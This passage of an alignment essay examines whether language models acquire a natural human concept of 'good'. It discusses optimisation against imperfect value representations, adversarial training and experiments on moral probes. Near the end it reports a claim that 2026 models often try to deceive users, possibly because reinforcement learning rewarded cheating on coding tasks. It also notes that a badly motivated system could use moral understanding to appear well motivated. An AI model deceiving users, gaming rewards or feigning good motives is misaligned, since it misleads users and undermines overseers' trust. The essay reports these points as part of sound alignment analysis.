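I(g(X); Y) = I(X; Y)

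Here I is the information one variable carries about another, and g is any reversible recoding of X. Stretching a space changes which points are neighbours but not how much information they carry about Y. The first commenter answered that nobody has shown that information determines one privileged set of concepts. If the reply about coordinates is right, however, similarity scores test Wentworth's hypothesis only indirectly, because they depend on distances or neighbours.

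### From apples to goodness

Moral concepts are a harder case than apples because they may depend more on the learner. One commenter on Kulveit's post argued from evolutionary psychology that human moral instincts are adaptations to living and cooperating in large groups of mostly unrelated primates. If so, people in different cultures would share a concept of good, while intelligent creatures with the social life of ants might not. Another commenter guessed that different kinds of agents won't reliably arrive at the human concept of "good", but that an agent trying to predict people might. Language models are in roughly that position, since they learn to predict human writing. That writing is full of praise and blame, so predicting it well takes some representation of what people call good.

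Kulveit illustrates the stakes with Claude Opus 3, an Anthropic model that leads some people to believe training can find a general concept of good. If that concept is natural, he thinks the prospects for giving AI systems more authority are better, and that people might even do harm by pulling those systems back towards narrower goals. If it is only convergent, it could agree with the human concept in a very large number of situations and still fail once important decisions depend on it. He writes that he doesn't know which is the case.

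### Why ordinary agreement may not survive optimisation

Having a system search for the action that scores highest on a model's moral concept is riskier than reading the model's moral judgements. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024) argues that a function an AI system uses to judge whether an action looks good may be right almost every time on natural inputs and still be unsafe to use in an enormous search, because the search may reach unnatural inputs where the function behaves very differently.

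Suppose one action in a million is overrated, meaning that it is bad but gets a higher score than any good action. If a system considers n randomly chosen actions, the probability that at least one of them is overrated is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the share of overrated actions. The table uses invented values of p.

| Actions considered | p = 1 in a million | p = 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001% | 0.0001% |
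| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 1 million | 63% | 9.5% |
| 10 million | over 99.99% | 63% |

A system that picks the best of ten actions will almost never choose a bad one for this reason, while one that picks the best of ten million almost certainly will. Even with nine out of ten errors removed (last column), the larger search is still more likely than not to choose a bad action. Real searches are guided towards high scores, so they could find an overrated action sooner than random sampling would.

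The post describes an experiment by Justin Gilmer and colleagues which shows that a simple network can make very rare errors. The network had to tell whether a point in a space with many dimensions lay on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.3. After a million training examples, it made no errors on 10 million new points. But the boundary it had learned was an ellipsoid, and most of its axes were too short or too long. Some points on each sphere therefore fell on the wrong side, and a test with random points was very unlikely to find them.

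### Pointing at a concept and correcting it

Optimists reply that developers don't have to write down human values, because a capable model will already represent them. *Convergence of abstractions* suggests building a fairly simple optimiser around this model and "pointing" it at the model's representation of human values. It describes this as a possible stage in a slower, iterative programme, though far from a sufficient plan for safe superintelligence. The idea avoids an older worry that programmers would forget to include something people care about, such as variety or freedom from boredom. Katja Grace has observed that image generators produce realistic faces without leaving out the nostrils, though nobody listed the parts of a face.

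Whether a representation is good enough to point at depends on its worst errors. Let V(x) be the true human value of an action x and U(x) the value that the model assigns to it. If the two never differ by more than ε for any available action, then the action x_U that the model rates highest satisfies

V(x_U) ≥ V(x_V) − 2ε

where x_V is the action that is really best. The system may overrate its choice by ε and underrate the best action by ε, so the loss can't exceed 2ε. The optimists are therefore right that the concept needn't be perfect. But the guarantee requires a limit on the largest error among all the actions the system could choose, and agreement on ordinary cases provides only an average over the cases somebody tested.

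People could also correct the concept as errors appear. In 2018, one of the main disagreements between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, was about how well that works. Yudkowsky expected that networks trained by gradient descent would always contain "squiggles", strange exceptions that a powerful intelligence could find, and that more computing power would not remove them. Christiano thought that a large enough network with enough data could probably become robust through adversarial training.

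*Ironing Out the Squiggles* cites later work by Guy Gaziv and colleagues as some evidence for Christiano's view. Gaziv's team searched for small changes to pictures that would alter the answers of adversarially trained classifiers, and found that the same changes altered people's answers. The changes were less than a quarter of the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs, and random changes of the same size had no effect on people.

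A commenter on the post objected that this method would be hard to apply to values. Adversarial training requires someone to specify what the attacker may change, and a system that can act on the whole world may change almost anything. It also needs correct labels. Researchers assume that a slightly altered picture of a dog still shows a dog, but a small change to a situation can make an acceptable act wrong. Asking people about every case would be slow, and Gaziv's result suggests that people have blind spots too. Correction looks more promising for systems that consider few options, act in familiar settings and let people inspect the results, because people are then more likely to recognise the errors.

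### Direct evidence on moral concepts

Few experiments have directly compared moral concepts in models and people. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), four models closely matched human ratings of 30 moral scenarios from earlier research. The researchers then changed a few words to shift the meaning. People's ratings changed, but the models' ratings changed much less, and those of GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini hardly changed. For example, people thought it wrong to set traps for stray cats but acceptable to set them for rats, while the models rated both as wrong.

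The answer about rats is not strong evidence by itself, because someone who objects to trapping rats has the concept of wrongness but applies it more widely than most people do. The general insensitivity to changed meaning is more worrying, since it suggests that the original agreement came partly from familiar wording. But none of the four models is close to the current frontier, so the result may not hold for newer ones. An older comparison, *The Moral Turing Test* (2024), found that two versions of a language model had different moral preferences and that models' judgements could differ from people's.

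Research on models' internals often starts from moral foundations theory, which traces moral judgement to a few basic concerns. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) lists them as care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, in later versions, liberty. The theory separates care, fairness and liberty, which protect individuals, from the other three, which bind people into groups. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect each concern in a model's activity. They can then compare the probes' directions with one another, as representational similarity analysis does with responses to different stimuli.

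*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models separate the moral foundations much as human-labelled text does, and that this separation already appears in pretraining, the stage when a model learns to predict text. It calls the models' encoding of moral concepts "isomorphic to human judgment", which is a strong phrase for this evidence because a model could separate the foundations partly by topic. Texts about loyalty tend to mention families and armies, and texts about care tend to mention illness and injury.

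*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) examined a similar worry in 14 models by testing whether "moral" features track moral content, normative judgement in general or cue words. It compared the share of an effect on pairs of moral examples with its share on pairs about other norms. A ratio of 1 would mean no special link to morality, and with the cue "socially" the ratio was 1.08. With a moral cue, the lean towards moral examples was only about one and a half times as large, so little of what the paper measured was specific to morality.

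The models distinguished right from wrong fairly well. On 400 scenarios that the researchers had not written, the typical model scored an acceptable act above an unacceptable one 84–93% of the time, depending on the set-up. But every scenario was about morality, so the test could not separate moral judgement from general approval.

The evidence from brains is even thinner. *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models* (2024) reports that training models on fMRI recordings of people considering moral scenarios did not consistently improve the models' brain scores or their accuracy on ETHICS, a benchmark of moral judgement.

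None of these experiments searched for actions that a model classifies as wrong but people don't, the way the metamer experiments searched for images that a model classifies as bears but people can't recognize. Such a search would be harder for moral concepts, because people disagree about more of the unusual cases.

### Having a concept and acting on it

A model could categorise things using the human concept of good without being motivated by it. A con artist, for example, has to understand trust to exploit it. One commenter on Kulveit's post made the same distinction between concepts and motives, noting that people understand egoism and altruism although nobody is entirely selfish or selfless.

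Decision theory keeps the two apart. An agent that plans ahead chooses the action

a* = argmax Σ P(s | a) · U(s)

where P(s | a) is the probability that action a leads to outcome s, and U(s) is how much the agent wants that outcome. The concept of cheating helps it to predict that an offer will cheat a pensioner out of her savings, which is a matter of P. Whether the agent avoids that outcome depends on U. Two agents with identical predictions can therefore act in opposite ways. Real language models may not divide so neatly, but the distinction shows what the evidence can cover. Similar representations, high brain scores and correct moral judgements are mostly evidence about the first part. A better grasp of what people approve of could even help a badly motivated system to appear well motivated.

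*Dialogue*, an exchange published in 2026, illustrates the gap between having a concept of good and acting on it. The alignment researcher known as davidad argued that frontier models learned a natural abstraction of good at some point between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. He thinks this happened because the most efficient route to strategic ability involves learning nearly all human concepts and making them more coherent. But he agreed that models in 2026 often try to deceive their users, and said they do not reliably act on the concept. He blamed this partly on reinforcement learning in coding tasks, which he thinks rewarded cheating.

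His opponent denied that either people or models had found such a concept. He argued that if morality were like calculus, we would expect an agreed definition and whole classes of solved problems, but people still disagree about abortion, eugenics and the limits of property rights. He also said that models give contradictory moral answers depending on the prompt. Davidad replied that people could calculate the area of a circle centuries before anyone defined an integral. He counted the rule of law and animal welfare as comparable moral progress.

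Davidad's confidence came largely from long conversations with models, and he thinks existing benchmarks capture the concept of good badly. Ivan Vendrov argued that either such observers are right or the models have convinced them of something false, which could happen without any intent to deceive. Davidad's opponent suggested that the answers people draw out of a model tend to reflect their own psychology and vocabulary. If so, someone who already believed in a natural concept of good would be likely to find one.
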